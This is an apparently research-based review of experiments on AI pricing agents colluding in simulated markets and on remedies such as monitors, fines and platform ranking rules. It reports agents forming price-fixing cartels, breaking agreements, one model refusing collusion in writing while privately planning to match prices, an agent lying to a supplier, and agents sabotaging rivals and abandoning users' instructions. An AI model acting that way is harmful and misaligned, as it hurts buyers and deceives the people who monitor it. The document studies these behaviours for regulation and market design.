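|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
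| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Results varied widely across the single-model markets, even though the market rules, instructions and data were the same. Claude and Gemini sellers captured most of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. GPT sellers captured none, but they were not competing. In 14 of their 20 markets, the average price drifted far above the monopoly level, and in two it fell below cost. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices. On average, buyers in these markets were slightly worse off than they would have been under a perfect cartel.

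Mixing models did not reliably lower collusion. The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect seemed to depend on which models were in the mix. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, and prices then fell. Gemini and Claude mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods. Since Gemini started and stopped higher, markets that included it tended to settle at higher prices. GPT kept changing its prices, and two GPT sellers were enough to prevent most markets from settling.

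The evidence for these mixing effects is weaker than the evidence that the models differ. In Lee's main test, none of the seven mixed combinations differed significantly from its single-model counterparts after correction for multiple comparisons. The combination of Gemini and GPT was less collusive than its counterparts in one batch of ten markets and more collusive in the next.

With one seller on each model, half the markets ended near the competitive price, and buyers kept almost all the benefit of competition. This was the experiment's best result for diversity, and it was significant in a second test after the same correction. But these markets also had only one Gemini seller each and included a GPT seller. Lee did not test Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek together without GPT, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or GPT's instability kept prices low.

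Gemini, which raised the price, earned the least of the three models that could collude. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small gap gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely responded to being undercut once prices had settled. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When all four models shared a market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

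An investigator who looks for the firm that profited most could therefore miss the firm whose agent raised the price. In the laboratory, the firm that used an algorithm against human rivals also earned less than those rivals.

### What a seller sees

The same model can also set very different prices depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of connecting it, mostly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer.

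In one setup, the model chose a new price every period after reading a raw record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. In the other, it acted only every 25 or 50 periods. It read a summary of how each price had performed for it, but not the rival's prices, and assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices. Software then drew the actual prices from those probabilities. The second setup costs much less because the firm pays for far fewer calls to the model.

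When both sellers used raw records, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15 percent of the total gains from trade. When both used summaries and probabilities, prices moved toward the competitive level and buyers kept 95 percent.

To see which part of the setup mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one part at a time in the two-seller logit market. Letting the model choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Shortening the raw record didn't lower prices either. But hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the raw record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and the full combination with decisions every 50 periods lowered it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs and results varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

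The agents' notes changed along with their prices. Agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes when they had raw records and could see rival prices, but in only 3 to 6 percent when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden. In some of the notes about rivals, for example, they planned to avoid a price war. Standard learning programs had used visible prices to find the competitive price sooner. Language models seem to use them to anticipate how a rival will react, which is closer to what the theory of repeated games assumes.

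Hiding prices from rivals does not always bring prices down to a competitive level, however. Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that used raw records with one that used summaries and chose probabilities every period. Cost was 0.10, buyers would pay at most 0.36, and prices up to about 0.13 counted as competitive. Late in the run, the market price averaged about 0.36 when both sellers saw each other's prices, and 0.26 when the seller with summaries could not see its rival's. That seller could still tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. In both runs, it often priced just below its rival and earned about two thirds of the profit or more.

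In three-seller markets that mixed these two kinds of agent, prices fell to about the competitive level. With only raw-record agents, three sellers cycled between high and low prices, while four settled at the highest possible price. Each result comes from a single run, so they are weak evidence about the effect of adding sellers, but they show that four sellers of identical goods can reach the monopoly price without talking.

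### Rivals that run on other software

Keppo and colleagues found in their experiments that prices never settled when a language model competed against a Q-learner. They suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to keep prices stable, and they recommend that policymakers encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm.

Collusion may have been disrupted because the Q-learner's partner was unfamiliar, rather than because it used a different algorithm. Keppo's team had trained each Q-learner against another Q-learner, and Q-learners also collude poorly with unfamiliar Q-learners. Without a test of that pairing, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The markets also lasted at most 1,000 periods, which gave the Q-learner little time to adapt.

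Bichler and colleagues found that different kinds of pricing software can quickly reach high prices together. They paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price one step after each sale and lowered it one step after each period without one. From the third period on, the language model charged the same price as the rule. The two split the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and the language model followed. Both reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

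Coin betting, a learning program that calculates from its rival's price what every other price would have earned, instead priced one or two steps below the language model and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and prices fell. These are also single runs, but they suggest that a rival's reaction to high prices matters more than whether it is a language model.

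Firms may have good reason to adopt language models even when prices stay low. A model working from summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of total profit against four standard learning programs over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. Ten runs of each pairing gave similar results, so this finding is more reliable than the findings from single runs.

### Dividing the market

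Sellers can also collude by dividing markets between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lee, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 two goods to produce. Each firm had a cost advantage in one of them. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good its rival could make more cheaply.

An example shows why this is profitable. Suppose the price of each good is 100 minus the total amount produced, and each firm has a unit cost of 20 for one good and 40 for the other. If the firms compete, each makes 33 units of its cheaper good and 13 of the other, both goods sell for about 53, and each firm earns about 1,289. If each makes only its cheaper good, the price rises to 60 and each firm earns 1,600.

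Unequal costs usually make it harder for sellers to agree on a common price, but here they give sellers an obvious way to divide the market. They also make collusion harder to recognize. Firms partly specialize even when they compete, so specialization alone isn't evidence of collusion. A firm's complete withdrawal from a good it could still sell at a profit is a much better sign.

### Prompts that another model improves

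Firms increasingly let software refine an agent's instructions instead of writing them by hand. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested how this affects prices. Two sellers running on GPT-5.2 shared one set of extra instructions. They traded in four simulated markets for 30 periods each, and then another language model studied the records and revised the instructions. Tian repeated this three times. The revising model could give general advice but not specific prices.

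Total profit did not change significantly. But prices became steadier, and by the third revision each seller's profit was closer to what it would have earned under a monopoly. The sellers also kept prices steady in four new markets. The revised instructions, which read like ordinary business advice, were to keep a stable gap to rivals' prices, raise prices when rivals did, avoid exact ties and stop experimenting after a couple of weak results. Two sellers that follow this advice can keep prices high without either knowing why.

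The result is modest evidence that optimization leads to collusion on its own. The improvement in individual profits was only just significant (p = 0.03), and the procedure aimed to maximize combined profit. A seller that tuned its instructions for its own benefit might learn to undercut its competitors. The experiment more closely resembles a vendor tuning one set of instructions on the results of all its customers, some of whom compete with each other.

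### Which differences break collusion

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, while Lee concludes that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things. Keppo's team changed one seller's goal or the data it could see. Lee gave all sellers the same goal and data and changed only the model. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

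A difference between sellers seems to matter when it stops one of them from following a price increase or keeping a high price. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices may miss the increase, and a short-sighted one keeps some of the gain from undercutting. A GPT seller that never stops adjusting its price can keep prices changing across the whole market. By contrast, the smaller and larger models in Keppo's experiment were both trained to imitate the same DeepSeek model and probably behaved similarly. They took more than twice as long to settle as two large models, but reached almost the same price. Gemini and Claude came from different companies, but both stopped changing their prices after the opening phase, and together they produced the highest index of all 11 combinations.

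The number of different models in a market is therefore a poor measure of its collusion risk. A marketplace operator would learn more by testing how its agents respond when a rival raises its price, and when that rival later undercuts them slightly.

Even the differences that weakened collusion rarely brought prices to the competitive level. One seller often held a high price while another charged slightly less. This arrangement requires no threat, and many tests for punishment would miss it. It can also persist when owners choose which model their sellers use. Gemini sellers earned less than the DeepSeek sellers that undercut them, but their index of 0.59 was still much higher than the 0.24 that sellers earned when all four used DeepSeek. The two owners of Gemini sellers would therefore have been worse off if both had switched to DeepSeek.

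## Experiments with messages, bargaining and enforced rules

Sellers that can only watch each other's prices have to guess what a price change means. With a message channel, one seller can propose a price and the others can accept it. Among human sellers, pairs sometimes colluded without talking, but groups of four or more generally did not. Language models often settle on a common price without messages, even in larger groups, so a channel may help them coordinate less than it helps humans.

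### Price floors and a listings board

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price for a product and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in round 1 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

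Sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price when they compete, so the matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they were well above the wholesale price of 10. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but reports neither the prices nor the number of games. The experiment is good evidence that agents quickly use a channel to agree on prices, but it doesn't show how much the agreement costs buyers.

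An operator that closes the private channel may mainly shift collusion from explicit to tacit. Buyers could pay as much when sellers tacitly match prices as when they agree on a price floor, and investigators would no longer have messages to prove an agreement.

Anthropic links this behavior to how alike the agents are. Agents with the same model, tools and history tend to make the same choice even when they have countless options. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 named their copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop, more than one agent titled its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In another group, the researchers asked each agent to create something impressive, and over half built one of two kinds of program.

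Such similarity could help sellers settle on a price without discussing it, but it can also end cooperation abruptly. The researchers had agents with a message channel play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do badly if everyone defects. The agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents working for different firms will have different histories and often different base models, so Anthropic expects them to behave less uniformly than in these tests, but still more uniformly than people would.

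### When buyers can refuse

Most pricing experiments simulate buyers with a demand formula, but *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers. Five sellers and five buyers traded lots of metal for 30 rounds, mostly using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. A lot was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. Sellers posted asking prices and buyers posted bids. If a bid was at least as high as the ask it was matched with, the two agents traded at the average of the two prices. In most conditions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest using these messages to collude.

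| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column divides total profit by the average profit per trade, so it is only approximate.

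Sellers who could send messages asked for higher and more similar prices. Another language model graded the sellers' private reasoning and found more attempts to coordinate when they had messages. But they seem to have traded only about half as many lots, and they earned less in total. Profits varied so much between sessions that the difference in earnings could be due to chance. Sellers with messages did better toward the end, so messages might have helped them in a longer market.

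The messages produced coordination but no joint gain over the whole session, so the result is hard to call collusion. Buyers were probably still worse off. By the same rough calculation, their total gain from trade fell from about $980 to about $410, mostly because fewer trades took place.

Agrawal and colleagues use $90, the midpoint between the sellers' and buyers' values, as the competitive price. But with five sellers and five buyers who can each trade one lot, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. A price of $96 could therefore result from hard bargaining by the sellers alone. The sellers' reasoning and messages are stronger evidence of coordination.

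The pressure for profit came from a message in which the sellers' chief executive threatened to decommission agents that did not keep healthy margins. For oversight, another model read the sellers' messages, and the sellers were warned that they could lose their trading licenses for colluding. If the overseer gave its highest suspicion score, the sellers could send only five characters at a time for the rest of the session. Oversight lowered the average price by about $4 when there was no pressure for profit, but made almost no difference when there was pressure.

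The choice of model had a smaller effect. The average price was $91.44 when all sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 with three GPT and two Claude sellers. The mixed group earned $638, the GPT sellers $603, and the Claude sellers $536, although these differences could also be due to chance. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their prices to close a deal. A mixed group can therefore charge less than the GPT group and still earn more if more of its offers lead to sales.

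### Agreeing without colluding

A seller may also propose an agreement that it intends to break. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test that Andon Labs runs, language models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July 2026 game between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottle for less than $2.15, and as soon as the others agreed, it charged $2.14.

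According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the same test, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then matched its price. In response, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. Management never intervened, so the sellers had no outside authority to enforce their cartel.

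The agreement was weak because a seller gained far more from one day of undercutting than it lost each day after the others matched its price. Suppose buyers purchase three bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine. At the agreed price, each seller sells one bottle and earns $0.65. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all three and earns $1.92, a gain of $1.27. Once the others match its price, each seller earns $0.64, a cent less than under the agreement. It would take 127 days of matched prices to cancel out Sol's one-day gain. If the others instead dropped their prices to $1.50, Sol would lose that gain in two days.

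Breaking the agreement also does little for buyers if the price falls by only one cent, from $2.15 to $2.14, which is still $0.64 above cost. If the sellers kept undercutting each other by a cent a day, the price would take another 64 days to reach the cost of $1.50. Whether sellers make or break an agreement is therefore a poor guide to what buyers pay.

The incentives in the game may make betrayal more likely than it would be between real firms. *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company's tests, quotes instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown in an earlier arena game with Claude Mythos Preview. If the July sellers had similar instructions, betraying the others would have made a seller safer, while a price increase that helped all of them equally would not.

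### How often the models form cartels

Andon Labs has run the arena with several generations of models. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models. The numbers for later games come mainly from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (both 2026).

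| Models | Games | Cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 (June) | 5 | Fable 5 started all of them; Opus 4.8 accepted invitations; GPT-5.5 never did |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 (July) | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 (September) | 4 | None |

Many of the July agreements did not last. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. We can't say which model was the least reliable partner without knowing how many truces each one kept.

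By September, Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and had never taken part. Its rivals were also new, so the change may not be entirely due to the model. Still, a marketplace operator that had tested Opus 5 would have learned little about how Opus 5.5, released within months, would behave.

In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, a difference this large would arise about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as high, so it sent at least a dozen times as many coordination emails.

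Fable 5 did not reliably avoid price-fixing, even when it had identified the practice as wrong. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". It also seemed to treat the market as a simulation in which no real people would be hurt, so it may behave differently in a real market.

NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* also describes a case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to fix prices while privately planning to match its rivals' higher prices instead of undercutting them. Someone monitoring only the emails would have cleared Fable 5 and flagged Sol, even though Sol undercut its partners.

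### Bargaining in private

The double auctions and vending-machine games do not measure whether sellers collude when each bargains privately with the same buyer, or whether a buyer's agent and a seller's agent collude against the people they represent. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) list negotiation among the areas where they still want to test their rules against collusion.

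In private negotiations, a seller may learn of a rival's secret discount only from a buyer who asks for the same price, and the buyer may be lying. In one of Andon Labs' September runs, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Sellers who expect such lies will find it harder to tell whether a cartel partner has cheated. Buyers' lies might therefore weaken a cartel, at least until the sellers find a better source of information.

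Collusion between the two agents in a negotiation is harder to define. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $60 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Changing the price within that range only shifts money from one person to the other. The agents could hurt both people only by wasting some of the possible gain, for example by failing to trade or by agreeing on extras that neither person wants. To test for this kind of collusion, researchers would therefore need to know what each person wanted and compare the deal with the best one available to both.

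Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to this problem, although it didn't involve a sale. Three agents, unaware of one another, received orders to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. They often sabotaged each other's work before settling the conflict. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents held a contest to find the fastest version, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent writing in Rust had planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would favor Rust.

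The losing agents had given up something their users asked for as part of a deal with other agents. But the users' instructions conflicted, and a truce may have served the users better than more sabotage. It is also unclear what the agents gained. This kind of cooperation is not collusion, but it means a user can't assume an agent will follow its instructions when it negotiates with others.

### A ban with no penalty

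A written ban on collusion is the easiest rule to try. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared such a ban with enforced penalties in a market where two firms each produced two goods. As in the earlier market-division experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. The firms could not communicate, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes. The researchers used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, and ran 90 markets under each of three conditions: no rule, the ban, and penalties.

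The researchers measured how far the firms had divided the market between them. In a competitive equilibrium with the earlier experiment's demand and costs of 40 and 50, the good that costs a firm less to make accounts for 64 percent of its output. The researchers counted collusion as severe if, for example, either firm concentrated more than about 84 percent of its output in one good. Collusion was severe in 50 percent of markets with no rule, 44.4 percent with the ban and 5.6 percent with penalties. The table shows the average severity on a scale from 0 to 4.

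| Models | No rule | Ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Penalties reduced the collusion score for all six combinations, while the ban had mixed effects. With no rule, firms using models from different companies colluded slightly more on average (3.2) than firms using the same model (3.0), so mixing models would not have been a substitute for enforcement in this experiment.

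The ban prohibited firms from coordinating output, restricting it to raise prices, or specializing in some products while leaving others to a competitor. It also warned that their decisions might be monitored. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that it failed because disobeying it carried no penalty. If the two firms fully divide the market at the most profitable output, each earns 1,800 per round, compared with about 1,444 under competition. The ban changed neither figure, and the agents still had instructions to maximize long-run profit.

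The ban may also have been hard to apply, because the agents had to decide for themselves how much specialization was too much. In a market with one product, an agent can obey an instruction not to collude by cutting its price. This difference could help explain why GPT-5 Mini did worse with the ban, whereas Keppo and colleagues brought the same model's prices down almost to cost by telling two sellers of a single product to avoid collusion.

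### What the penalties added

The penalties followed a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the evidence that moves it from one state to another. A fixed program checked for sudden simultaneous changes in output, outputs that stayed unusually similar, high concentration and heavy specialization. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of its profit for the round, and as a last resort a temporary suspension. Firms that stopped dividing the market could return to good standing. Every round, each firm received a notice about its own status and its rival's.

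To deter collusion, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the profit it adds:

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

Here p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. Full market division adds about 356 to each firm's profit per round. A 35 percent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so the fine would deter a firm if it applied in at least 56 percent of rounds. A 100 percent fine would need to apply in only 20 percent of rounds.

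The program issued firms 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 markets. The first penalty took effect around round 5 on average.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the fines, because the notices also advised firms to diversify their production. Advice repeated every round and tied to a firm's own conduct may work better than a general ban, even without a fine. A third version with the notices but no fines would help separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

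The program also checked for concentration and specialization, the same features the researchers used to measure collusion. Two firms could pass its checks by each making some of both goods while still producing too little overall. Total profits were 16 percent lower than with no rule, but part of that drop came from the fines. The evidence that penalties broke up market division is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lowered prices for buyers.

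### Penalties the sellers never see

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) measured prices directly. He used the same two-seller market as Fish and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model and no messages between sellers. The table shows the results from seven markets per rule, using the profit-focused instructions. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

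| Rule | Average price | Price index | Markets above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the instructions | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning told sellers that someone was monitoring the market. It had a larger effect on prices than the ban had on market division in the governance-graph experiment, but prices in most markets stayed above the competitive level. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only seven markets per rule and one model. When the instructions instead reminded sellers that undercutting wins sales, prices were already slightly below the competitive level, so there was little overpricing for the warning and the damages to reduce.

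Under the damages rule, a seller's reported profit was its ordinary profit minus the expected cost of being caught. The chance of detection rose with the market price, and the damages grew the longer a seller overcharged. Garra did not tell the agents about the formula, and their plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed it. They apparently charged less because high prices had earned them less in the past. Penalties can therefore affect language models that don't understand them, as long as the penalties are reflected in the profits the models learn from.

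A real regulator would find this rule hard to copy because its formula measures overcharging against the competitive and monopoly prices, and neither is known with any certainty in a live market. A governance graph based on output and market shares needs less information, but sellers can more easily satisfy it without lowering prices.

The third seller brought prices down without undercutting aggressively. It chose random prices around 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. Its presence lowered the competitive price to about 1.38, and the two language models charged even less. Some of the drop is ordinary competition from an extra seller, and some may come from the difficulty of coordinating with a rival whose prices follow no pattern. Garra considers adding a seller less practical than damages because someone has to enter the market and sell the product.

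## Simulated marketplaces with AI buyers and a ranking platform

The demand formulas in most pricing experiments assume that every buyer sees every offer. On a real marketplace, a platform chooses which offers to show, and the buyer may be an AI agent with its own habits. The platform's choices and the buyer's habits affect how many sales a seller gains by cutting its price and how long it keeps them, and therefore how tempting it is to undercut competitors.

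The traditional checklist considers mainly the size of buyers, but how AI buyers search and choose also matters. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that systematic distortions in AI buyers' choices could change the shape of the demand curve sellers face. Even buyers who always picked the lowest price did not keep prices down in some of the markets Bichler and colleagues tested.

### Buyers that take the first offer

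In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which language models acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received priced proposals and paid for one. It was instructed to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

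When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But all the models strongly favored whichever proposal arrived first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. Even in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the first proposal won 60 percent of the time and the third won 13.3 percent.

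The study did not test collusion. The researchers drew the businesses' prices at random, and no agent learned from earlier rounds. Any effect of the bias on collusion is therefore an inference. In a made-up example, four sellers offer the same item, which costs them $10, to 100 buyers who would pay up to $20. Each seller is the first to answer 25 of the buyers. The table shows a seller's profit both if all the buyers compare prices and if 60 of them take the first offer at any price up to $20.

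| | All buyers compare | 60 of 100 take the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers charge $20 | $250 | $250 |
| One seller undercuts by a cent | $1,000 | $550 |
| Sellers compete | $0 | $150 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.75 | 0.75 |

First-offer bias cuts a seller's immediate gain from undercutting by $450, from $750 to $300. But it also softens the punishment, because even in a price war a seller can charge $20 to the 15 buyers who take its offer because it came first. The two effects cancel out, so the sellers need the same patience as before. The bias does change the competitive outcome. If every buyer took the first offer, each seller could charge $20 without losing any buyers, so the monopoly price would also be the competitive price. First-offer bias may therefore lead to high prices that look like collusion but come from ordinary market power.

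The real effect depends on how much cheaper a later proposal must be to win, which the reported shares do not measure. Sellers might also compete to answer first, as Bansal and colleagues warn, and spend money on speed instead of lower prices or better products.

More sellers may not help much if buyers' agents contact only a few of them. Most of the models in the study contacted a small fraction of the businesses they found, however many there were, so the number of sellers on a marketplace can overstate how many compete for any one buyer. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 also reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

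More recently, Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied the order of listings rather than the order in which offers arrive. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models. The agents were less likely to look at lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller than among human shoppers. Position affected the agents' final choice mostly at low reasoning effort. This makes it plausible that more careful agents would also wait for a second proposal, but the study didn't test that.

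*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the weight buyers' agents put on price varies widely by model. A price cut that wins many customers when buyers use one model could win few when they use another, so the mix of models matters among buyers as well as sellers.

### Sellers that adapt to AI buyers

The businesses in Magentic Marketplace did not adjust their prices to the buyers' habits, but the sellers in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) did. In its simulated car-rental market, six language-model sellers each set a daily rate and two extra fees with the help of a pricing tool. The 200 renters were also language models, and half of them received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on for them.

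With the sellers' terms held fixed, the assistants saved their users $13.70 per day. Once the sellers could adapt, they raised the daily rate by $4.40 and cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. The daily rate rose even though renters with assistants paid less overall, so a test for collusion on such a market should use the total price.

The sellers' base model affected the fees more than the renters did. When Huang and Xiao replaced only the sellers' model, the share of offers with no extra fees rose from 19 to 87 percent. They did not test whether the sellers were colluding. Rates were still changing by about $2 per period at the end, so the sellers had not settled on a steady price.

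Other recent simulations with AI buyers leave the same gap. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) represents the sellers by calculated payoffs and does not observe them learning. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as both buyers and sellers to study deception about quality, but fixes the prices.

### Ranking rules that reward price cuts

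A platform can increase the reward for undercutting by showing cheaper sellers to more buyers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied two rules that do this, using theory and simulations with Q-learning sellers.

Under the simpler rule, the platform shows buyers only a fixed number of the cheapest sellers. Competing sellers then cut their prices to cost so that they aren't left out. Buyers get lower prices but less choice. The next table applies the theory to Lee's four-seller market. Buyer surplus is the average gain per buyer compared with buying nothing.

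| Sellers shown | Price if they compete | Buyer surplus | Price if they fully collude | Buyer surplus | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 2.05 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.93 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Hiding one seller works well if the sellers compete, but it backfires if they keep colluding, because they lower their price only slightly, which does not make up for the missing product. In this market, hiding one seller also makes collusion easier to sustain, because a price war then leaves the sellers with no profit. Showing only one seller makes collusion harder, but a threshold of 0.75 would rarely stop sellers that reprice often.

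The second rule also takes past prices into account. The platform shows only the cheapest seller, and that seller keeps its place in later periods unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This protects a seller that undercuts a cartel from punishment. Suppose Lee's four sellers agree to charge 1.80 and share the single place equally, each earning about 0.14 per period on average. If one charges 1.79, it wins the place and earns about 0.55. With a margin of 0.80, a rival could take the place back only by charging less than 0.99, which is below cost. The seller can therefore keep earning 0.55 in every period, so staying in the cartel is not more profitable, however patient the seller is.

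All four sellers can see this, so they compete for the place from the start and drive the price down to cost. Buyers see only one product, but their surplus is 1.00, almost as much as under ordinary competition and far more than the 0.36 they would get under a cartel.

The simulations broadly matched the theory. In their 2020 working paper, Johnson and colleagues report that the simple rule lowered prices but did not always make buyers better off, especially when the algorithms put a high weight on future profit. Buyer surplus rose by more than 35 percent in the best cases under this rule. Under the second rule, it sometimes rose by more than 75 percent, even when the algorithms put a high weight on future profit. According to the published version, rules of the second kind stop the algorithms from taking turns and splitting the profit.

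Under the second rule, a seller loses its place even if it raises its price for a legitimate reason, such as a higher cost. In a supplement, Johnson and colleagues consider a version in which the platform reopens the place at random. Prices still fall to cost if the reopenings are rare enough and the margin is large. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) tries another approach to differences in cost, in which the platform learns to set a price ceiling based on the prices two sellers post and shows every seller at or below it.

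These studies modeled buyers with a demand formula, but ranking by price could be especially useful when the buyers are AI agents that take the first offer. The platform would compare prices before the buyer's agent received any proposals, so a seller that cut its price would win sales even if the agent never compared prices itself.

### How the platform makes its money

A platform may not want lower prices. If it takes a percentage of sales and sellers' costs are close to zero, both rules from Johnson and colleagues can reduce its income. This could be a problem in markets for digital goods, where an extra sale often costs the seller little. When sellers' costs are high enough, the second rule can raise the platform's income by bringing in more buyers.

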